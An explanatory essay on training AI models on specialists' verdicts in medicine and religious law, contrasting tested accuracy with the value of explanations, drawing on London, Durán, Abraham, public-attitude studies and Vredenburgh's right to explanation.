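# Can AI match specialists by learning from their judgements, and does it matter if it cannot explain itself?

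## How a model learns from experts' decisions, and where the reasons go missing

A machine-learning model can learn a specialist's skill at deciding cases from past decisions. Developers collect cases along with the experts' decisions, then adjust the model until it predicts those decisions well. Most of the worked examples come from medicine, including models that grade photographs of the skin and retina. Rabbis and computer scientists have discussed doing the same for Jewish religious law, which has a very large archive of decided questions.

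An expert judging a case can give both a verdict, such as "malignant" or "permitted", and a rationale, meaning the stated reasons for that verdict. Training on verdicts means fitting a model to cases paired with verdicts, with no rationales in the data. The model's decisions may be as good as the experts' even if it gives no reasons for them, and people disagree about how much that matters.

### A mole, a stew and a fast

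A dermatologist looking at a photograph of a dark mole checks it for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution over time, a rule of thumb that Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) cite in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*. If the dermatologist answers "melanoma", a pathologist can later examine the removed tissue to check the diagnosis. Specialists make a similar judgement when they look at retinal photographs of people with diabetes and assign one of five grades of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels, from "none" to "proliferative".

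In the religious case, a cook who keeps the Jewish dietary laws spills a little milk into a pot of meat stew and asks a posek whether anyone may eat it. Halakha, Jewish religious law, forbids cooking meat and milk together. A posek is a scholar who rules on how halakha applies, especially where earlier authorities are inconclusive or no clear precedent exists. The posek may simply answer "permitted", under an old rule that disregards milk making up less than a sixtieth of the whole. A harder question may call for a responsum, the posek's written answer. Responsa go back some 1,700 years and seldom consist of only a yes or no. Even the shortest ones from the early medieval academies usually cite a supporting passage of the Talmud.

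Moshe Koppel directs Dicta, an Israeli laboratory that builds software for studying Jewish texts. In an essay for Mosaic, he sorted questions of Jewish law by difficulty. The easiest need only a reference book, such as which blessing to say over blueberries. Others, such as kitchen accidents with milk and meat, need a competent local rabbi. Harder questions turn on delicate personal circumstances, and the hardest are new problems of wide importance, such as the use of new digital devices on the Sabbath.

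In Islam the corresponding scholar is the mufti, who is qualified to give an opinion, called a fatwa, on fiqh (Islamic jurisprudence). A Muslim with diabetes may ask a mufti whether to fast during Ramadan, and the mufti may answer "you are exempt", perhaps adding that the Qur'an excuses the sick and that the questioner's doctor expects the fast to do harm. A fatwa is advisory, unlike a court's judgement, and the questioner can go to another mufti. No later test comparable to a biopsy could show that the scholar was wrong about the stew or the fast.

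### One step of training

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic governed by weights, adjustable numbers that fix how strongly each intermediate result counts. The photograph goes in as numbers, and in some systems the patient's age and medical history go in with it. The network computes a score for every possible diagnosis, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The training program then computes the loss, which measures how badly the prediction fits the expert's verdict:

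loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the expert's answer)

The loss is 0.01 when the model assigns the expert's answer a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 when it assigns a probability of 0.01. The program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, changes each weight slightly in that direction, and moves on to the next cases.

Suppose a model must choose between melanoma, a benign mole and anything else, and the expert has said melanoma. The model gives melanoma a probability of 0.20, so the loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. Calculus shows that, to reduce the loss, the melanoma score should rise in proportion to the gap between its probability and 1, and every other score should fall in proportion to its own probability. If one update changes the scores by exactly these amounts, the probabilities change as follows.

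| Diagnosis | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (the expert's answer) | 0.200 | +0.80 | 0.504 |
| Benign mole | 0.700 | −0.70 | 0.394 |
| Anything else | 0.100 | −0.10 | 0.102 |

The loss is now 0.69. Real updates are usually far smaller, and they change the weights, which the model uses for every photograph. An update made for one photograph therefore also changes the answers for similar ones, which is how the model learns to handle moles that no expert has labelled.

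*A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a full-scale use of the procedure. The researchers, mostly at Google Health, took 14,021 cases from an American service in which dermatologists diagnose from photographs sent by other clinics. Between one and 29 dermatologists reviewed each case and listed up to three diagnoses in order. The researchers turned these lists into votes, scaled the votes to add up to 1, and trained the network for 100,000 steps of eight cases each. Because a case can have several diagnoses, the loss is an average of the −ln terms, weighted by the votes. Leaving aside an extra weight given to rare conditions, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the dermatologists' shares of the vote, so the training target is a distribution of expert opinion.

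### Where the reasons drop out

The loss depends only on the model's probabilities and the expert's verdict. If one dermatologist calls a mole melanoma because of its ragged border and another does so because it has grown since spring, their verdicts produce the same label, the same loss and the same change in the weights. Two models that give identical probabilities also get the same loss, however they arrive at them. A model trained on a posek's answers about spilled milk might learn to estimate the proportion of milk in the pot. It might also rely on the word "drop" in the question, if people who write "drop" are nearly always told "permitted". As long as both methods give the same answers in the data, training cannot favour the one that follows Jewish law.

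A model trained this way may rely on the same features as experts, which are often the features that predict best. But training doesn't require it to do so, or to explain in words how it reached its answer. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* describes a well-known skin-cancer network, published by Esteva and colleagues in 2017, that performed as well as 21 dermatologists. The network had generated its own diagnostic criteria for melanoma during training.

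Sometimes experts record their reasons, but the training data doesn't include them. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, trained a retinal model on more than 1.6 million graded images. For a separate set of test images, three retinal specialists discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. One specialist then reviewed the 193 images where the majority grade of three general ophthalmologists differed from that consensus, and noted a likely reason for each difference. In 69 of them the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In 39 the dispute was whether a mark was an artefact, such as dust on the lens, and in 30 whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. A trainee doctor would learn a good deal from those notes, but the model's training labels contained only grades.

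Koppel recalls that many early artificial intelligence projects tried to formalise what experts said about their field, and that by the 1980s researchers had found it more effective to skip these accounts and let a program extract its own rules from examples. This gain in effectiveness meant losing the experts' reasons, which the older systems had kept.

A network with millions of weights is usually an opaque model, meaning that people can read every weight and still not understand how the model got from a photograph to "melanoma". An interpretable model, such as a short formula that adds up a few weighted measurements, lets a person follow how it produces each output. Developers can train either kind on experts' verdicts, but even an interpretable model shows only how it reached its own answer, which may differ from how the experts reached theirs.

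### Three things that count as explaining

When someone complains that a model "cannot explain itself", the complaint may concern any of three abilities.

One kind of account describes the system's mechanism. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) compares this to explaining how gravity works or how to bake a cake, which can be done by stating general rules without mentioning any particular falling object or cake. Liu and colleagues can describe their skin system completely in this sense, from the pixel size of the images to the number of training steps. But the description is the same for every patient, so it doesn't explain why the system classified a particular mole as melanoma.

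A faithful explanation identifies what actually produced the output in a particular case. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* proposes that an explanation should let an observer determine how much a particular input influenced the result. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives examples from credit scoring: an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards the refusal, or the bank's model would have approved the same applicant at 50. For opaque models, such statements come from post-hoc explanation, a separate method applied after training, and they are faithful only if they correctly describe how the model produced its output.

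A justification, by contrast, gives reasons why a verdict is right by the standards of its field. It need not describe how anyone reached the verdict, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out. The rule of one part in sixty justifies eating the stew, even if the model output "permitted" because of the word "drop".

Philosophers similarly distinguish the reasons that justify a person's action from the reasons that motivate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) imagines a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the minister may be introducing it to help a spouse's low-sugar drinks company. In that case, an explanation that cites obesity justifies the tax but misstates the minister's motive. An accurate explanation would cite the company, which doesn't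 justify the tax.

Whether people need the faithful account or the justification depends on what they want to do. An engineer looking for a fault needs the faithful account, since a sound justification could hide the fault. Górski argues that a refused borrower needs the justification, because a list of weighted inputs does not show whether the refusal was proper. A questioner who wants to know whether a ruling rests on good law is in much the same position.

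### Agreeing with specialists, and being right as often

The claim that a model "matches specialists" is ambiguous too. It can mean that the model gives the same answers as specialists, or that it is right as often as they are. Testing the second meaning requires scoring both the model and the specialists against a reference standard that does not simply repeat the specialists' opinions.

Liu and colleagues reported that on 963 test cases their system's first diagnosis was correct 67 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for dermatologists and 45 per cent for primary care physicians. "Correct" meant agreeing with the pooled opinion of three other dermatologists. The data included no pathology results to confirm the diagnoses, because doctors rarely biopsy a rash. The result shows that the system predicted a panel's opinion slightly better than individual dermatologists did, but not how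 often the panel was right.

In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) notes that experienced haematologists disagree about borderline bone marrow cells. A model trained on one person's labels learns that person's version of the standard. If the labels are decided by majority vote, they no longer show that a cell was borderline. Gitau writes that 94 per cent accuracy against such labels does not mean that the model matches clinical reality 94 per cent of the time.

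A model's agreement with experts proves little when the experts disagree with each other. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) suppose that each expert gives the majority answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.6. An expert would then score about 60 per cent against the majority, and a coin toss would score 50. They checked this on chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists, testing three other radiologists against the majority label. The three averaged 95 per cent accuracy where the five had agreed, but only 63 per cent where the five had split three to two. A weak model can look like a specialist on the split cases because specialists barely beat chance on them.

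Cino and colleagues found a related limit in skin images. They showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, a mix of 190 hard images, which all their networks had misclassified, and 80 easy ones, which all the networks had classified correctly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the dermatologists' agreement with the dataset's labels was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the hard ones. Poor image quality accounted for part of the difference. A model that did only as well as a dermatologist on images like the hard ones would be wrong very often. Whether a model can do better than the experts it learned from depends on how the experts' errors are distributed.

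For religious rulings, agreement with a specialist is much easier to define than being right. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 answer to a reader, the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham objected that a network needs correct answers to learn from, and that authorities on Jewish law dispute a great many of them. He allowed that a network trained on a single posek (an authority who issues such rulings) might reconstruct that posek well. In a later column, *Man and Machine—May the Lord Save*, he described an experiment that would train a machine on everything a posek hears and sees, together with the rulings, and compare its answers with those of human scholars on new questions. That experiment would measure agreement, but Abraham was writing about correctness when he added in the same column that the method does not matter if the machine reaches the right result.

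### Models that have read the reasons

Language models differ because their training data include reasons as well as decisions. Such a model learns to predict the next word of a text instead of a diagnosis, using the same −ln loss. When the text is a responsum, the words to predict include its citations and arguments. Many such texts are available. Koppel counts around 10,000 volumes in one digital collection of responsa and related works, and over 100,000 in another library of Jewish books. Tzohar's *Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings* mentions millions of responsa.

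A language model trained this way can always give reasons for its answer, but those reasons may have played no part in producing it. It can write them after the answer or before it, in a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many current models generate before replying. In April 2025 a reader of Abraham's column described giving Grok, a chatbot, many responsa by Rabbi Asher Weiss and asking it to predict Weiss's answer to a new question, about the therapeutic use of dogs at a Hasidic school. Grok predicted a careful ruling with possible conditions. Weiss focused on the children's welfare and dismissed the other considerations. When asked why its prediction was wrong, Grok wrote several fluent paragraphs about its lack of human feeling and its habit of covering every angle. The exchange offers no way to tell whether those paragraphs describe what happened in the network.

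There are three main positions on how much the missing reasons matter. The first is that a model deserves as much reliance as the experts if careful tests show it is right as often as they are, even if nobody can say how it decides. The second is that a verdict without reasons is defective even when it is correct, because the people it affects cannot examine it, contest it or learn from it. The third is that developers do not have to choose between accuracy and explanation, because they can build models that decide as well as opaque ones and whose reasoning people can follow.

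## The view that proven accuracy is enough

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posted a thought experiment on Twitter. A cancer patient has to choose between two surgeons. One is an AI that cannot explain how it works and cures 90 per cent of its patients, and the other is a human who cures 80 per cent. Hinton asked readers whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

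Out of every hundred patients, the AI surgeon would cure ten more than the human. Hinton asked whether the AI surgeon should be banned, so even a reader who would choose the human can answer no. The example assumes that both cure rates were measured correctly and apply to the patient who is choosing. People who think accuracy is enough disagree about how much evidence those assumptions need.

Hinton also doubts that human experts can explain themselves much better than AI can. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he gives the example of reading a written number, which people and neural networks can both do without being able to explain how. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* also calls the human brain a black box, but adds that a patient can at least question a doctor about a decision.

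### London's argument from medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the view its fullest defence in 2019. He was answering the demand that a medical system, like a human consultant, should be able to show that its advice follows from sound medical principles. He thinks it is reasonable to ask structural engineers for this kind of justification, because they know which loads and materials matter to a bridge, can calculate whether a design will stand, and can explain their choices to the people who will use the bridge.

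London argues that medicine is rarely in that position. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. Experience and trials showed that both drugs worked.

Where doctors did have a theory, it was often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more breast tissue made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. Another plausible theory led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow. This treatment also harmed patients. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually start from some theory of the disease.

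London next argues that doctors' own judgement can be opaque too. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trials, so doctors adjust for age, other illnesses and much else. It may be unclear what information they are using, or whether an equally qualified colleague would decide the same way. A hospital choosing between a doctor and an opaque model therefore often cannot see how either reaches a decision, but the model is easier to test.

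London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, careful testing is a better reason for trust than an explanation. Preferring a less accurate model because people can follow it means more missed diseases and more unnecessary tests. He called a blanket preference for such models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, reports this criticism alongside opposing concerns, for instance that opacity can hide biases and make it unclear who is responsible for harm.

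London also doubts that making models interpretable would help much. Researchers might find, for example, that a model predicts which patients will return to hospital partly from a negative cocaine test in their records. They still wouldn't know why those patients come back or what a doctor could do about it. Interpretability may even lead people to mistake such an association for a cause.

The historical cases support testing more strongly than they support doing without explanations. Radical mastectomy shows that a trial can overturn a convincing theory, but a hospital could run the trial and also ask for an explanation. The aspirin comparison is imperfect too. Patients in an aspirin trial take the same drug that later patients will take, whereas a model produces a new verdict for each patient, and a trial shows only how often such verdicts are right. London's conclusion is narrower than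 his phrase about prejudice suggests, since it concerns fields where causal knowledge is poor, and engineers would still have a duty to explain.

### What counts as evidence of reliability

If testing is to replace explanation, someone has to specify which tests a model must pass. The philosopher Juan Durán has worked on this problem through a theory called computational reliabilism. He and Nico Formanek set it out for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), and he and Jongsma applied it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). It builds on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge which holds that a person has good reason for a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the person cannot describe that process.

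Durán and Jongsma imagine "dose-AI", an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may believe its next result if it is a reliable system, and the theory expresses this as a comparison of two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable system) > P(next results are trustworthy, given an unreliable system that has so far been lucky)

A good record alone doesn't establish that a system is reliable. Two systems could have identical records of good doses, one through skill and the other through luck, and staff would have reason to trust only the skilled one's next dose. Durán (2025) makes the same point in *Beyond transparency* by defining reliability as a propensity, meaning that the system would usually be right across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not yet come up.

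Staff cannot observe a propensity directly, so they need signs of it, which Durán calls reliability indicators. Durán and Jongsma take four from the earlier work on simulations. The right-hand column below lists ways a hospital might apply each one to dose-AI.

| Indicator | A possible check on dose-AI |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Compare its calculations with known solutions, and its doses with clinical data |
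| Robustness analysis | Vary the model's assumptions and see whether the recommended dose survives |
| History of successful and failed implementations | Find out how well the same methods have worked elsewhere |
| Expert knowledge | Have cancer specialists judge the design and the results |

Durán's example of a bad history is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients radiation overdoses. Its developers had not tested the software thoroughly, operators could make little sense of its error messages, and the machine had no backup safety mechanism for software failures. An investigator could count these faults against the machine without tracing how the program computed any dose.

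High accuracy can also mislead, as Durán shows with a 2016 experiment by the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang. They trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still thinks that the network's output gives nobody grounds to believe that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the model did not include, and he questions whether the network would score as well on larger and more varied data.

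This example shows how Durán differs from anyone who would accept a test score alone. A strict defender of accuracy could say that Wu and Zhang needed a better test, with photographs from new sources. Durán would also want the system to be consistent with the relevant science, and to hold up under debate and replication by other researchers. The first requirement brings back some of the reliance on theory that London distrusts.

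Durán and Jongsma offer their theory as an alternative to revealing how a model works internally. They argue that a program that explains another program is itself an algorithm, and that people need a reason to trust it too. But they also list transparency as a further indicator that could add to a system's reliability, which makes explanations one kind of evidence among several. In their *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they add that trust comes in degrees and that they have not ranked the indicators.

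The missing ranking matters when a doctor and a system disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects to the advice to follow the more reliable of the two, because which one is more reliable can change with the level of comparison. A model might be better across all skin lesions, for example, while the doctor is better at the rare type that this patient may have. The paper concludes that computational reliabilism cannot yet settle such disagreements.

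Durán and Jongsma do not say that reliability is enough for action. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction and be trying to keep the baby safe. Accuracy gives them a reason to believe the result, but they still have to weigh the risks of treating against those of waiting.

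### Michael Abraham's case for a machine posek

Michael Abraham makes a parallel argument about Jewish law in his 2023 column *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings (Column 590)*. The English text on his website was translated from Hebrew with ChatGPT and may have lost nuances, according to the site, but the main argument is clear.

Abraham distinguishes formal authority from the authority of an expert. The rulings of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, were binding because of the body that issued them. A present-day posek, who rules on questions of Jewish law, has no such formal authority. People may rely on a posek's rulings because someone who knows the law well is probably right, but they have no duty to obey. Some local rabbis do have binding authority, but only because their community has accepted them, and Abraham remarks that a community could just as well appoint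 a cattle herder. He sees no reason in principle to forbid people from relying on a machine that proves as expert as a posek.

In the column, Abraham answers Rabbi Yaakov Ariel, who had said that halakha is decided by human common sense and that a computer's reasoning, however sophisticated, is not human thought. If Ariel fears that the machine will make mistakes, Abraham replies that poskim can assess its rulings on a range of cases, and that it could also take the examinations for rabbinic ordination. If Ariel means that a computer lacks the authority to rule, Abraham replies that no living posek has that kind of authority either.

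The ordination exam is weaker evidence than the assessment by poskim. Abraham himself suspects that a machine would do quite well on it, because as far as he can tell it doesn't test original thinking. A pass would be little evidence that the machine could answer the new and difficult questions for which people most need a leading posek.

Ariel had also cited a saying that it is better to have a Torah scroll checked by a person who made a mistake than by a computer that made none. He attributed it to Rabbi Menashe Klein, author of the responsa collection *Mishneh Halakhot*. Scribes copy these scrolls by hand, and checkers look for errors that would make a scroll unfit for use. Abraham points out that fear of error cannot be the reason for the preference, because the computer in the saying made no mistakes. He calls the idea absurd and attributes it to the same fear that makes people reject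 self-driving cars even if the cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do.

In January 2024 a reader of the column offered a better defence of Ariel. The Talmud says that someone who asks one sage and is told that something is forbidden should not ask another to permit it. The reader inferred that the questioner adopts the sage's opinion as their own, and may therefore follow a lenient ruling even though other authorities are stricter. On this account, the ruling must come from someone who is bound by the law and would follow the ruling themselves. A machine that copies a posek's calculations has no opinion for the questioner to adopt.

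Abraham answered that the reader had assumed, without proving it, that a machine's ruling cannot stand against a stricter opinion. He added that a well-trained machine would usually be following some lenient human authority anyway. He said even the reader would not rush to adopt Klein's saying. People have scrolls checked because the scribe may have erred, and a completely reliable computer would remove that doubt.

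They disagree about what a ruling is. On one view, it is an act that only someone bound by the law can perform, so no test result will qualify a machine. Abraham consistently treats it as information about the law, which a better-informed machine can supply. When another reader asked whether a gentile's ruling would then be valid, he replied that there are no valid rulings, only people who know and people who don't. He also rejects Rabbi Yuval Cherlow's objections, including the point that many questioners want a relationship with a rabbi as well as an answer.

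In *Halakhic Ruling by AI*, a short exchange from 2025, Abraham answered a related objection based on the saying that the Torah "is not in heaven". The questioner took this to mean that God gave the law to human beings, so their honest understanding prevails even over objective truth. Abraham replied that the machine imitates human judgement and rules as a human would have, which is again a claim about agreement with human scholars.

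In column 590, Abraham writes that practical questions of Jewish law mostly have no single true answer, and that right and wrong apply to the arguments instead. This raises a further difficulty for his own proposal, because poskim assessing a machine on that basis would need to read its arguments, and a model trained only on verdicts would have none.

### What patients and the public choose

People often say they want AI systems to explain themselves. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) asked whether people would give up accuracy to get an explanation. Two citizens' juries of 18 people each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, met for five days in February 2019. The jurors roughly matched the English population in age, sex and education. They heard expert witnesses and discussed the evidence before voting.

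The 36 jurors chose among three systems in four scenarios. One system explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than human experts. Another gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the experts. The third was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanation. The table shows how the jurors voted.

| Scenario | Full explanation, below experts | Partial explanation, equal to experts | No explanation, above experts |
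|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting for a job | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the stroke scenario, 86 per cent of jurors chose the unexplained system, and in the kidney scenario 92 per cent did, although 23 of the 36 had said before the juries began that they were not very comfortable, or not at all comfortable, with fully automated decisions. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where winners need to know that they have won but not the order in which the balls came out. In the other two scenarios, jurors wanted explanations so that rejected applicants could improve or people could find and challenge bias.

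The contrast between medicine and the other fields may be partly due to the witnesses. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker from a stroke charity. In the other scenarios, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruiters, but not from people the systems would judge. The organisers also told jurors how accurate each system was, so the votes don't show how people would react to accuracy figures they had reason to doubt.

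Larger studies also found that people prioritised accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. In one, 170 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that an AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", for 20 uses. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Representative samples of 258 people in the United States and 246 in Britain gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68, where 3 meant "moderately important".

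People cared most about explanations when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. But when Nussberger and colleagues made participants trade explanations off against accuracy, participants put accuracy first in those same conditions. Asking people only whether explanations matter therefore won't show how readily they give them up.

More recent evidence is less favourable to the accuracy view. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 paper, cites surveys of dermatology patients by Haggenmüller and colleagues. The surveys used conjoint analysis, in which people choose between imaginary systems and researchers calculate how much each feature influenced their choices. Explainability accounted for 26.6 per cent of the influence and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6 per cent. Among patients who had used AI before, the figures were 29.5 and 16.0 per cent. In addition, 41.6 per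 cent of patients said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor the doctor could trace its decision.

These results can be partly reconciled with the juries' views. In a conjoint survey, a feature's weight depends on the range of values shown, so accuracy will seem less important if the hypothetical systems are about equally accurate. The jurors faced a deliberately stark choice and had days to consider it. But the dermatology patients use the kind of care in question, and their answers make it hard to say that patients in general want accuracy above all.

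Doctors seem to want explanations more than the jurors did. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88 per cent preferred explainable AI, though it did not ask them to give up any accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, more than 70 per cent fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace an algorithm's steps. Doctors have to answer for their decisions, which may explain part of the difference. Some are content with evidence that the system works. An intensive-care physician interviewed for *Building a house without foundations?* was one of them, but still thought it was generally important to try to provide explanations.

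### Reliable for which patients?

The main objection to relying on tested accuracy is that a test covers only the kinds of people and conditions included in it. The number of patients also matters. If each of Hinton's surgeons had treated 100 comparable patients, the ten-point gap would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0 to 20 points. With 1,000 patients each, the interval would narrow to between 7 and 13, and most people would accept that the AI surgeon was better for patients like those.

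Now suppose that 20 of the AI surgeon's 1,000 patients have an unusual form of the cancer, and that the AI surgeon cures only 10 of them. If it cures 890 of the other 980, its overall rate is still 90 per cent. A human surgeon who cures 80 per cent of both groups would be the better choice for those 20 patients, but they couldn't tell this from the overall figure. In a hospital where half the patients have the unusual form, the AI surgeon would cure about 70 per cent and the human would still cure 80 per cent.

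Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that advised on cancer treatment. He describes it as a success in the United States, although he notes reports that IBM exaggerated many of its claims about the system. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. This shows that hospitals could not assume the American results would carry over, although disagreement with local doctors doesn't establish that Watson was wrong in each case.

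A model can also be accurate at a different task from the one its users have in mind. London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and this extra treatment kept more of them alive. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct. London replies that the network accurately predicted who would die under existing care. That accuracy did not justify using it to decide who needed intensive care.

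His remedy is for regulators to allow a model only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test the model on data from several settings to find the circumstances in which its accuracy breaks down. Before hospitals adopted it, a trial would compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and audits would continue afterwards as patients and treatments changed. Durán also treats reliability as provisional, so a system that keeps failing no longer deserves trust.

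Continued testing would eventually reveal the AI surgeon's weakness if someone recorded the form of each patient's cancer and compared the groups. By then, some patients would already have received the worse treatment, and if the form was rare, it might take years to collect enough cases. Retraining the model could correct the fault, but the hospital would then have a new model to test. This kind of testing also requires outcomes that can be counted. No outcome will ever show whether the stew was permitted, so the only way to keep testing a machine posek is to ask more poskim to assess its rulings.

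## The view that a verdict without reasons is defective

Tests can show how often a model's verdicts are right, but critics of opaque models argue that a right verdict can still lack something people need. They disagree about what is missing. Some think doctors will make poor use of a system they cannot understand. Others worry that nobody can challenge a verdict given without reasons, or that a judgement about what someone ought to do must rest on reasons rather than correlations. Some religious scholars add that a ruling has to come from a person with the standing to give it. A model could meet one of these objections without meeting the others.

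### The doctor has to act on the output

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, answer London's charge that preferring less accurate models is a lethal prejudice. They agree that such models put patients at risk. But they argue that a diagnostic model affects a patient's health only through what a doctor does with its output, and the doctor may follow it, ignore it or misread it.

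They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. This tendency is most common among experts in the program's field, people who have seen the program make even minor mistakes, and people who find it opaque. A dermatologist who uses an opaque model to assess moles could easily belong to all three groups.

A simple calculation shows how a less accurate model could then come out ahead. Suppose that whether the doctor follows the model has nothing to do with whether the model is right about that patient. Then:

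share of correct decisions = d + f × (m − d)

Here d is the doctor's accuracy alone, m is the model's accuracy, and f is the share of cases in which the doctor follows the model. If a doctor is right 75 per cent of the time, an opaque model with 90 per cent accuracy, followed in half of cases, would raise the doctor's accuracy to 82.5 per cent. An interpretable model with 85 per cent accuracy, followed in 90 per cent of cases, would raise it to 84 per cent. The opaque model would give the better result only if the doctor followed it in more than 60 per cent of cases.

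Doctors also want different things from a system. Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews by Carrie Cai and others in which some pathologists wanted the system to be as accurate as possible. Others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves, and one said it didn't have to be very accurate for that. A pathologist who uses the system this way may care more about why it marked an area than about how often it's right.

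London has a good reply, because the trial he calls for would measure the doctor and the model together. If doctors ignored an opaque model, its measured advantage would shrink or disappear. Before giving up any accuracy, the hospital could also try to change the doctors' behaviour, for instance by showing them the model's record.

Hatherley and colleagues offer no trial in which patients did better with a less accurate but interpretable model. They accept that opaque systems could bring substantial benefits, and object only to a blanket preference for accuracy. Both sides agree that patients' outcomes should decide the matter, but they disagree about which model to choose before anyone has run a trial. London would put the burden of proof on the less accurate model, while Hatherley and colleagues think the better choice is often uncertain.

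### Reasons as a means of challenge

After 2009, Washington, D.C., scored its teachers with a complex proprietary model called IMPACT and used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) uses the case to argue that people have a moral right to explanations from powerful institutions, whether those institutions rely on algorithms or impenetrable bureaucracies.

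In her account, a right limits what decision-makers may do. A limit counts as a right only if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and does so better than the alternatives would and without imposing too great a burden. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives to satisfy those rules, and get mistakes corrected. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and much of the labour market.

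Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for having it or for applying it to the case. A causal explanation tells people what generally produces the result they want, for example which habits tend to lead borrowers to repay their loans. An institution could provide both without faithfully explaining how a model produced each output.

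Her example is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly throughout the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had no work and properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing how the system had handled their own case.

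Vredenburgh thinks evidence of unfairness is not enough, and that people also need to be told the reasons for a decision and have free access to experts who can help them use those reasons. In 2012 and 2013, an American named Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before. His father complained to the federal agency that handles job discrimination, with only the score as evidence. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position would not have known that the score gave them grounds for complaint.

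Her right allows some opaque models. An institution can use a complex model to make decisions and describe its general rules in simpler terms. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also draws this possibility from her work. The right does not apply when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high and the institution is distributing benefits, a fairly abstract explanation may be enough. But if it is imposing harms or deciding on entitlements, she would rule out an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to understand how to comply.

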